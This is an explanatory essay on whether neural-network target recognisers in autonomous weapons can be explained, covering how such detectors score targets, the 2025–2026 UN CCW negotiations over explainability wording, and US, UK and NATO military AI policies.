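# Explainability of neural networks as a test for permissible weapons

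## How a learned target recogniser works and why it is called opaque

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the examples of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on emissions from radars and jammers, and close-in systems, which identify incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading and shoot them down. Engineers wrote the rules that these weapons follow and can say why one of them fired. Newer designs use a neural network to identify targets. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules, and its engineers often cannot say why it classified one object as a target and not another.

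Some governments, humanitarian organisations and scholars hold that states should restrict or ban such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely tied to the Geneva Conventions, wants binding rules for autonomous weapons in general. ICRC (2026) warns that without timely agreement, the emerging patterns of development and use may become hard to reverse. Wood reports that both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a relevant factor, but argues that it matters less to the soldiers who use a weapon than to the engineers who design and repair it. To judge that dispute, readers need to know what the network does and what about it nobody can explain.

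### From the sensor to the attack

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. In a hypothetical case, a crew sends one to search a 5 by 5 km area for self-propelled howitzers, which are heavy guns on armoured, usually tracked, hulls. Its target recogniser is a neural network that turns sensor data into a score for whether an object is a target, and the munition attacks anything that scores 0.8 or more. No person looks at the pictures after launch.

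Safdar, Akram and colleagues describe a real network of roughly this kind, an infrared vehicle detector, in *YOLOatr* (2025). It takes a thermal image of 640 by 640 pixels, has about 7.09 million adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and processes each image in 4.5 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nine brightness values under the grid by the nine weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function that mostly suppresses negative values. A grid with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives large sums where warm metal borders cool ground. This produces one new picture per grid, and the next layer processes those pictures in the same way. After many layers, a single number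 may depend on a large patch of the original image and thousands of weights, and nobody has assigned that number a meaning.

The last layer proposes rectangles around possible objects and computes a raw total *z* for each rectangle and each class of vehicle. The function s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 1.39 becomes 0.8, and 2.3 becomes 0.91. A line of ordinary code in the munition then compares the howitzer score with 0.8. If the score is 0.8 or above, the code passes the rectangle's position to the guidance system and the munition dives. Otherwise, the search continues. This comparison is easy to explain, but it is hard to explain why the arithmetic before it produced 0.91 for one object and 0.4 for the one next to it.

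Radar target recognition has more stages. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design, which Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, proposed in 1993. A quick pre-screening stage discards ground that obviously holds no target, a discrimination stage separates real candidates from natural clutter, and a classification stage assigns each remaining candidate a target type. Radar images look little like photographs, and speckle, geometric distortion and complicated scattering make them hard to read by eye, so a person who doubts a classification cannot easily check it by looking at the image.

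Someone has to choose the threshold, which here is 0.8. With a higher threshold, the recogniser would miss more howitzers but mistake fewer other objects for them. Wood assumes that militaries acting in good faith will tend to prefer a higher threshold and accept the extra misses. But the same threshold may not prevent false alarms equally well in every case. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025), a paper on finding small infrared targets, observes that the threshold often needs adjusting to prevent false alarms in standard detectors of the YOLO family, which includes the network of Safdar and colleagues.

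A score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the object is a howitzer. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether 87% is enough to engage and what the other 13% means. Part of the answer depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the area holds two howitzers and 200 other vehicles, and the recogniser gives 0.8 or more to 90% of howitzers and 1% of the other vehicles. That 1% is the false engagement rate, the share of encountered non-targets that the weapon would attack. On average, 1.8 howitzers and 2 other vehicles would pass the 0.8 threshold, so more than half of the objects the munition would attack would be the wrong ones.

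### How training sets the weights

The network learns its seven million weights from examples. Safdar and colleagues first set them to random values, which give random scores. They took 3,600 infrared frames of each of four vehicle types, labelled with the vehicle's position and type, and used 70% of them for training. The frames came from a US Army database of vehicles filmed driving round a 100-metre circle in the desert, by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 km.

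A training step starts with a batch of frames, 32 in this case, going through the network. A formula called the loss then measures how far the scores lie from the labels. For an object that really is a howitzer a common choice is −ln s, so that a score of 0.3 costs 1.20 and a score of 0.9 only 0.11. Calculus gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would grow if that weight grew slightly. The program then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction,

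new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and turns to the next batch. Safdar and colleagues ran through their training frames 100 times.

This procedure lowers the loss using whatever features of the images help, and no step directs it to barrels, turrets or tracks. Some of those features may be spurious, meaning that they accompany the target in the training data but are not part of it. Deep networks score about 99% on MSTAR, the standard public radar set of ten military vehicles, under its standard test conditions. Yet *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a network trained only on the ground around the vehicles still identified them better than chance.

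Accuracy can also collapse when conditions differ from those in training, a change engineers call distribution shift. Safdar and colleagues trained their network on vehicles at 1 to 2.5 km. At those same distances it reached 99.6% in mean average precision, a common measure of detection accuracy. At 3 km it reached 37.7%, with 62.2% for the T-72 tank and 16.3% for a pickup truck. The probable reasons they give are smaller targets, blurred structure and different clutter. These are sensible guesses, but the test does not distinguish between them, even though the researchers had built the network and had access to all its weights. They also list as a limitation that they did not compare accuracy with the rate of false alarms, which would be the first thing to check for a munition.

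### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they understand. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale of the model.

Secrecy means that someone who could disclose the weights, training images or test results declines to. It is common with military recognisers. Safdar and colleagues attribute the shortage of labelled infrared images of military objects to confidentiality. Explanation methods don't solve this problem, because a ministry that withholds the network can withhold the explanation too. The solution is to give access to those who have to check the weapon.

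A battery commander or a lawyer with full access to the files might still lack the expertise to understand them. Training or a specialist adviser helps. An explanation method might also help if its output is easier to understand than what it explains, but according to Puscas, most of the visual tools remain comprehensible mainly to machine-learning experts.

The remaining source of opacity is scale, which explanation methods are meant to address. The network of Safdar and colleagues performs about 16.4 billion arithmetic operations on each image. A person doing one per second without stopping would need some 520 years to work through a single frame. They would then have a correct record of the computation, but still no reason for the result that anyone could state in a sentence. Wood distinguishes practical limits of this kind, where a human could in principle work through the code, from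 genuine barriers to understanding, and gives deep neural networks as an example of the latter. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because every operation in a deep network can be inspected. Inspection does not supply a short description of what the operations do together, and it is an open question how often a short and accurate one exists.

Some computer scientists dislike the phrase "black box" for this reason. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told Canadian parliamentarians, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that it is very easy to look into such a system. He sees the difficulty as the system's complexity and the fact that humans designed how it learns but not the details of what it learns. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and argues that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its design,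 goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes. He thinks the opacity that matters is created by powerful institutions. He has a point about weapons, where secrecy may well hide more than mathematics does. But we can know that the designers wanted a howitzer detector, and that it found 95 howitzers in 100, without knowing whether the gun or the flattened ground around it raised the score.

### One decision or the general pattern

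An explanation is an account that a given person can use, and it may cover one output, such as why an object scored 0.91, or the network's general behaviour. Puscas describes LIME, a popular method for explaining single outputs, which alters parts of an input, records how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. She adds that it has at times proved unreliable. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to a score, also usually cover one image at a time.

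Explaining a recogniser's general behaviour means describing what it responds to. For example, long thin hot shapes on a broad warm body might raise its howitzer score, and snow might lower it. Explanations of single outputs are not enough for such a description, because even good explanations of a hundred desert frames do not show how the recogniser will behave in a wet forest.

For the loitering munition, the difference matters in practice because of when each explanation is available. Before launch, the munition has not yet detected an object, so the crew can have only the general account or explanations of old test images. An explanation of the actual target is produced in flight, when nobody is watching. It can help only those who examine the strike afterwards, if the munition transmitted its data before it exploded.

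### Explainability, predictability, reliability, traceability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the common wish that artificial intelligence should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A weapon can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Explainability is whether an explanation in the sense above can be given. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a weapon will do in given circumstances. Wood compares sophisticated AI systems to animals in combat roles, since a handler may know very well how a dog will behave without fully knowing why. A crew that has seen the munition fly 2,000 times over the same kind of desert, against the same vehicles and decoys, may closely forecast its hits and errors there, though not necessarily elsewhere, even if nobody can explain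 any of them. The same UN institute's list of publications (UNIDIR, 2021) summarises a report on data problems in autonomous systems, according to which performance in real use cannot always match performance in tests, and some failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate.

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as intended in stated conditions. A simple howitzer recogniser might use two handwritten rules to attack anything that is hotter than its surroundings and has a long tube sticking out. Its choices would be easy to explain, but over farmland in August it would attack combine harvesters with their unloading pipes out. It would therefore be explainable, and even predictable, but very unreliable at detecting howitzers.

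Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, design choices and steps behind an output. If the munition had transmitted its last frame and the maker had kept the exact weights and training images, investigators could run the frame again, get the same score of 0.91, and list every image used to train the network. But they would not learn from this what in the frame made the score high.

### The legal rules

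International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, printed in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives (such as an enemy howitzer) from civilian objects (such as a harvester), and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.

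Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It may therefore be unlawful to hit a howitzer while it is beside a full clinic, even though the howitzer is a lawful target. The recogniser's score for howitzers does not account for the clinic.

The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm proves excessive. If nobody watches a munition after launch, people have to do most of this before launching it.

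Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, notes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers usually work from the intended circumstances of use, so a munition approved for open desert needs fresh legal advice before it is used over farmland.

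None of these rules mentions explanation. Boothby asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating under the Protocol's ban on indiscriminate attacks if nobody can explain its outcome. He also asks whether good test results are enough, when a system may have found the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where a failure would do more harm.

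## Proposals to restrict weapons that cannot be explained

The existing rules on attacks do not mention explanation, so a ban on weapons that nobody can explain would need new wording. Its drafters would have to decide whether it applies to the model inside the weapon, the weapon's effects, what its users understand, or the records it leaves behind. For example, a loitering munition with an opaque network could be banned under a rule about models but allowed under a rule about records.

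Most of the proposed wording comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group of its member states drafted "elements of an instrument", which could be used in a future treaty. The group works by consensus, so a few states can keep a word out of the text. Its last session, in September 2026, gives the fullest picture of states' views on explainability. The transcripts of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), were produced by speech-recognition software and have no official status, so the delegates' statements are paraphrased here.

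### Model, effects, users or records

A model rule would forbid some kinds of network however well they performed on the test range. Under a strict version, the munition's recogniser would be unlawful, and the maker would have to switch to an interpretable model, simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly. No delegation asked for such a rule in the debate on explainability on 2 September 2026, though most people probably picture something like it when they hear of a ban on black-box weapons.

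In the UN drafts, the provision closest to a restriction on unexplainable weapons concerns learning during a mission. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 working draft of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), recommends that states ensure these systems cannot significantly change their mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning". A network whose weights stay fixed after training would comply, however opaque it is.

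An effects rule concerns what a weapon does on the ground and leaves designers free to use any model. The best-known example is the ICRC's 2021 recommendation to ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted and explained". Read literally, this bans a weapon if any one of the three conditions is not met. That reading would ban a munition whose crew could predict its hits and errors over familiar desert but could not explain why they happen.

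The 2021 wording is open to interpretation because it uses the word "sufficiently" and because it refers to explaining effects. If the munition destroys a combine harvester, one explanation is that the harvester scored above 0.8. Another is that the network responded to the harvester's unloading pipe as it would to a gun barrel. The first can be given without looking inside the network, and the wording does not specify which explanation would be enough.

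The UN drafts contain a rule on weapons' effects that does not use the word "explained". The December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls this prohibition essential and says that the prohibition and a separate paragraph on explainability and related qualities together put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

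The same paper proposes two provisions that a treaty would need beyond those in the draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It does not propose a ban on weapons with unexplained effects. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), in November 2026 the ICRC again asked for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. The ICRC now seems to treat explainability as a supporting requirement and predictability as the test for a ban.

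A user rule requires that certain people can understand the weapon well enough to do their jobs. The December text has mild versions of this rule. It recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces", as well as testing and training so that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are "understood". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty, wants a legal duty to ensure that users have an adequate functional understanding of the system. Its *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, argues that people can understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

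Britain offered the most precise user rule. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 2 September, its delegate wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. Those people include engineers as well as commanders, so the rule would partly address Wood's point that explanations matter most to those who design and repair a weapon.

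Rules that require users to understand a weapon rarely specify how deep that understanding must be. A crew may know that a munition confuses harvesters with howitzers, and keep it away from farmland, without knowing why it confuses them. On most readings that would count as a functional understanding, though not as an explanation of the network.

A records rule would require states to keep what investigators need to reconstruct an attack. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, proposed in a joint statement that states keep enough records, such as operational logs, to recount and review how the weapon functioned. The next day, Nottingham University, also an observer, defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The munition could satisfy a records rule if it transmitted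 its images and scores before impact.

In arms control, "traceability" can also mean tracking where a weapon is, which caused some confusion. India opposed the word "traceable" in the draft but proposed that states trace weapons and keep records of them throughout their life to keep them from terrorists. The British delegate explained that the technical term normally refers to the history of an AI system, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person.

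### How explainability entered the draft

Human Rights Watch, which also campaigns for a treaty, reports that the text adopted in September 2026 removes all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The four terms had appeared in some earlier drafts and not in others.

| Date | Document | Which of the four terms it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None |
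| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, paragraph 39(c) | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggested changes | All four, without "adequately" |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Predictable, reliable and traceable |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | None, according to Human Rights Watch |

The terms predate the 2026 draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes working drafts from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. When the terms appeared in the 2026 draft, France said they had been reintroduced, and Stop Killer Robots said they had been reinstated. France also traced the qualifier "adequately" to the group's 2023 report. The December 2025 text, which contained none of the terms, therefore departed from language that delegations already knew.

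At an online consultation on 28 January, observers pointed out that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). In March, Stop Killer Robots asked for all four terms to be restored.

Explainability returned in the draft final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to 7 July. The ICRC says paragraph 39(c) of the draft "imposes requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on how autonomous weapons operate and function. "Imposes" is a strong word, because the paragraph was part of a set of non-binding elements and began with "should", as Norway reminded delegations in September. Even at its strongest, the UN text only recommended explainability. The prohibition was in a different paragraph, on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit.

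In August the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested a revised version of the paragraph, renumbered 40(c). He removed "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and extended predictability to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Under the new version, a weapon should identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and its functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable.

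Removing "adequately" made the paragraph look absolute, which gave several states that might have accepted the four terms a reason to object. Turkey argued that nobody can guarantee complete predictability in a learning system, or in any complex system, including one that humans operate. France welcomed the return of the four terms but said that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Australia wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, and it asked for "adequately" or a similar word. Singapore and Japan agreed. Norway thought that a reader in good faith would never take the paragraph to demand certainty, but it could accept the extra word.

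Without the adverb, a strict reader could treat the paragraph as a model rule, because nobody can fully explain how a deep network functions. The adverb would let each state decide for itself what is adequate, so few weapons would fail. France and Australia evidently wanted this flexible reading. A state that wanted to exclude opaque networks would have needed to specify how much explanation is enough and for whom, and none did.

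### Why some states opposed it

The United States rejected a free-standing duty to understand a weapon. Its delegate said that humanitarian law contains no such norm and that any requirement should be tied to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under the American rewrite, states would have tested a weapon's reliability to ensure that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects could be understood. The rewrite did not include predictability, traceability or explainability.

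Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates objected mainly to vague terms. Israel said it was unclear what standard "explainable" and "traceable" set, or how they relate to compliance with the law. India was willing to accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two terms, which have no common interpretation and whose consequences for weapon design are poorly understood. The Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, and warned against treating terms without an agreed definition as absolute technical requirements.

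Russia, too, said that it did not understand what the concepts meant or how states would apply them, and offered to help define them. It is unclear how serious this offer was. A week later, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that there was no convincing argument for any additional restrictions on these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

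China asked to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", which would have left only "reliable". It cited sovereignty, arguing that international rules should not reach too far into domestic affairs and that states need room to regulate according to their own circumstances.

The complaint about vagueness has some force. Nottingham University tried to answer it on 3 September by defining each term, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. It defined explainability as an understanding of a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition can be written into a treaty, but it does not require understanding why the weapon behaves as it does. A crew with a thorough test report could claim to understand all four without knowing what in an image raises the score. The opponents were therefore right that the word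 was unsettled, but that is also a reason to take up Russia's offer and define it.

Israel raised the same objection to the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and wanted to delete "anticipated". It argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected civilian harm with the information they have, but does not make a weapon unlawful because its effects are hard to anticipate. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle. Austria replied that the prohibition had long been in the text and fully reflected existing law. If Israel's reading is correct, predictability is not a separate condition for a lawful weapon, and explainability is even less likely to be one.

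On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This would limit any explainability rule to explanations that a state gives to its own people. Foreign governments and independent investigators would have to accept the state's explanations on trust.

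### The case for keeping it

Pakistan gave the most complete argument for the four terms "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Another paragraph of the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with humanitarian law. They can anticipate those effects only if the weapon is predictable, and they can depend on their judgement only if the weapon is reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as anticipated. Other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations, and Pakistan held that neither is possible after an attack unless the weapon is traceable and explainable.

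This answers the American objection for two of the terms. A commander who has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage needs some idea of what the weapon will hit, even if humanitarian law does not contain the word "predictable". Utrecht University likewise called predictability an implicit operational necessity.

Accountability is a less convincing argument for requiring explainability, because logs may show who launched the munition, over what area and based on which test results, and that may be enough to hold someone responsible. Pakistan did not say what an explanation of the score would add. Brazil also linked explainability to accountability but did not explain how the two are connected.

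Italy came closer to giving a reason for requiring explainability in particular. Its delegate said that if the people responsible for a weapon understand how it reaches an outcome, they can identify its biases, assess their possible effects and correct them. A howitzer recogniser that responds to flattened ground, for example, may score very well in tests where every howitzer stands on flattened ground. Somebody who could see what the recogniser responds to might notice the problem before the weapon was used in a place where farm vehicles also flatten the ground. The argument depends on explanation methods being able to reveal such problems.

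Ireland and the ICRC responded to the objection that the terms go beyond existing law. Ireland called humanitarian law a floor, not a ceiling, and said that this group was supposed to develop it. Both pointed to the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby traps, which repeats general rules and then adds specific ones. Ireland noted that these include technical design specifications that general humanitarian law does not clearly prescribe. The precedent seems sound, because states have written engineering requirements into this treaty before. However, an inspector can check whether a mine meets a design specification, and nobody proposed a comparable check for explainability.

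Peru wanted to keep the whole paragraph, saying its requirements help secure compliance with the law. Spain called "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" cornerstones of compliance. Mexico, Chile, Belgium, Austria, Armenia and Panama also wanted the terms in the text. Ukraine, which has the most recent experience of large-scale drone warfare among the states in the debate, supported the paragraph as common sense, arguing that any responsible user wants a weapon to be predictable and reliable. It did not mention explainability or traceability.

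### Two attempts at a compromise

Britain accepted that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, but considered them well established in technical usage and in national and multilateral statements on responsible military AI. It proposed keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable" because it understood traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, which it considered so close to explainability that one term would be enough.

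However, the munition could be traceable without being explainable, or the reverse. Investigators could rerun a stored image and still not know why it scored high, or an operator might see a helpful explanation on a screen that nobody saved. If states dropped traceability, they would lose the requirement that is technically easier to meet and easier to verify.

Utrecht University and its partner suggested a way to do without paragraph 40(c). They thought its contents would be safer spread across several paragraphs than listed as four disputed terms in one. In their view, the rest of the draft already covered most of the substance. The prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing, biased data and stable performance covered reliability. The requirements that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects covered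 explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered, so they proposed adding a sentence on operational logs to the paragraph on investigations.

The plan works better for some terms than for others. Predictability more or less means being able to anticipate effects, and keeping logs meets most of the requirement for traceability. But people can understand what a weapon can and cannot do from test results alone, so replacing "explainable" with "understood" in a text removes the requirement to find out why a network picks its targets.

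### The adopted report and the new mandate

On the morning of 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some states did not accept the terminology as agreed legal language, while many others considered it very important. He said he had clarified what the concepts meant and required in this context. He also changed the opening of the paragraph to say that states should ensure a weapon "can be understood", because he said they could hardly ensure that people do understand it. The American proposal had used the same wording the day before.

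The draft dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable", the opposite of what Britain had suggested. The chair did not mention the deletion in his overview. Chile put its concern about the deletion on record that afternoon. Stop Killer Robots said it did not see why the word had been removed, and Nottingham University said the remaining terms were incomplete without it.

Few states seem to have minded much about the loss of explainability. In that afternoon's opening round, six states expressed regret or concern about the loss of another paragraph, on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, but only Chile objected to the loss of explainability. Peru, which had defended the term a day earlier, praised the draft's provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability. Most delegations were tired of the text by then and wanted to protect the package as a whole,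 so their silence does not prove indifference. But no state in that round made explainability a condition for joining consensus.

The member states soon removed the other three terms as well. On the evening of 4 September the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its official end, and the member states continued among themselves. According to Human Rights Watch, they finished in the early hours of 5 September with a text that contained none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say who insisted on this deletion.

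The chair's summary to the preparatory meeting fits that account. He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons can be understood, and he used none of the four terms. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The remaining requirement was close to a mild user rule, and its wording was very similar to what the United States had proposed.

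The text then went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

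Countries agreed to spend two years developing an international pact on "killer robots". Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. A News reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and recalled that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

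The September report described its elements as without prejudice to future discussions, so a state can still propose putting explainability back in the text. The proposal will need the consent of the governments that opposed the word in September.

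## Explainability rules that militaries have set for themselves

The United States left explainability out of its rewrite of the UN text, but the Pentagon has required it of its own weapons since January 2023. Britain and NATO have similar rules. Under all three sets of rules, the armed forces judge how much explanation is enough.

### What the American rules require

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, titled "Traceable", requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with the help of transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Despite its title, the principle concerns how well people in the department know the system in general and has little to do with reconstructing a particular output.

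The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reprints the five principles and applies them to AI in weapons. It also requires weapons to be designed with appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), a director of studies at the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that this requirement was new and links it to the rise of deep learning after the first version of the directive in 2012. He adds that it follows the ethical principles, although they do not contain the word "explainable".

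The line requires that relevant personnel be able to explain the technology, but not that a commander or an outsider be able to follow the explanation. It covers technologies and data sources and does not mention individual outputs. In the case of the loitering munition that hunts howitzers, an engineer who could describe the network's layers, the origin of its training images and the reason for the 0.8 threshold would probably satisfy the line without knowing why a harvester scored 0.91. A stricter reader might object that explaining a recogniser includes saying what it responds to. The directive's glossary defines neither "explainable" nor "relevant personnel", so the department can choose the less demanding reading.

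The "appropriate" amount of explanation depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the system. A munition for use near villages should therefore need more explanation than one for use in empty desert, but the directive includes no scale for deciding how much more.

The requirements for operators are more modest. Their interface must be "readily understandable", show the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are. A crew could meet all of these requirements with good manuals and practice. This difference resembles Wood's view that engineers need explanations more than soldiers do.

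### Approval, waivers and refusal

Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual targets or a specific group of them. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group, so a munition that attacks any howitzer it finds in 25 square kilometres is autonomous. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it. It would need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If the army later wanted to use it over farmland, and this went beyond what the officials had approved, the munition would have to go through both reviews again.

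At each stage the officials check a list of conditions. Explainability is not named on either list, but it is covered indirectly because officials must verify consistency with the ethical principles. Before fielding, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An explanation of the fault would help, but engineers can also retrain a network on new images and see whether the fault goes away.

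The officials who review a weapon all belong to the government that wants it. If they refuse approval, the department may not develop or field the weapon, but that decision rests on the review as a whole. The directive doesn't specify what happens when a weapon fails only the explainability requirement.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the design requirements, so the munition would still have to be explainable, but the people best placed to notice if it wasn't would not review it. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review without a waiver, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The explainability requirement still applies to them, and to semi-autonomous weapons.

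Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and called for national law in addition to the directive. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. If the same recogniser flew on an unarmed scouting drone and passed coordinates to a gun crew, the explainability line would probably not apply to it, although the 2020 principles would.

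### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

Britain's rule is broader than the American one because it also covers outputs. *The UK's AI Principles* gives the official definition, under which AI-enabled systems "and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to achieve this. The guide counts developers, operators and decision-makers among those individuals. A British battery commander would therefore have to understand a score of 0.91 in some sense. Knowing how often objects with that score turn out not to be howitzers might be enough, since "appropriately" leaves the required level of understanding open, as it does in the American text.

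The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the ministry's AI to follow five principles, including this principle of understanding. According to *Principles into Practice*, a training card for defence staff, JSP 936 emphasises transparency, explainability and interpretability in design, so that operators can understand and predict what a system does. It also requires suitably qualified and experienced personnel.

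JSP 936 is the Ministry of Defence's principal policy framework for AI, but it is not an Act of Parliament, and breaching it would not in itself make a weapon unlawful. Outsiders also have trouble judging how strictly the ministry applies it. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the requirements in the public part and describes practical challenges in implementing them.

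NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes an "Explainability and Traceability" principle, under which AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Allies can check this through review procedures at NATO or national level. The principle does not specify who should be able to understand the applications. It is a political commitment that each ally applies to its own forces, so an ally can depart from it without a waiver and faces no set penalty.

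The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not legally binding either. Under it, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent to and auditable by their own defence personnel. The wording closely follows the "Traceable" principle. It includes "transparent" and "auditable", as Directive 3000.09 does, but not "explainable", so the United States asked less of other states than it had just asked of its own engineers.

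| Document | What people must understand | Who must understand it | Force and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles, 2020 | Technology, development and operating methods | Relevant personnel | Department policy, applied to weapons through Directive 3000.09 |
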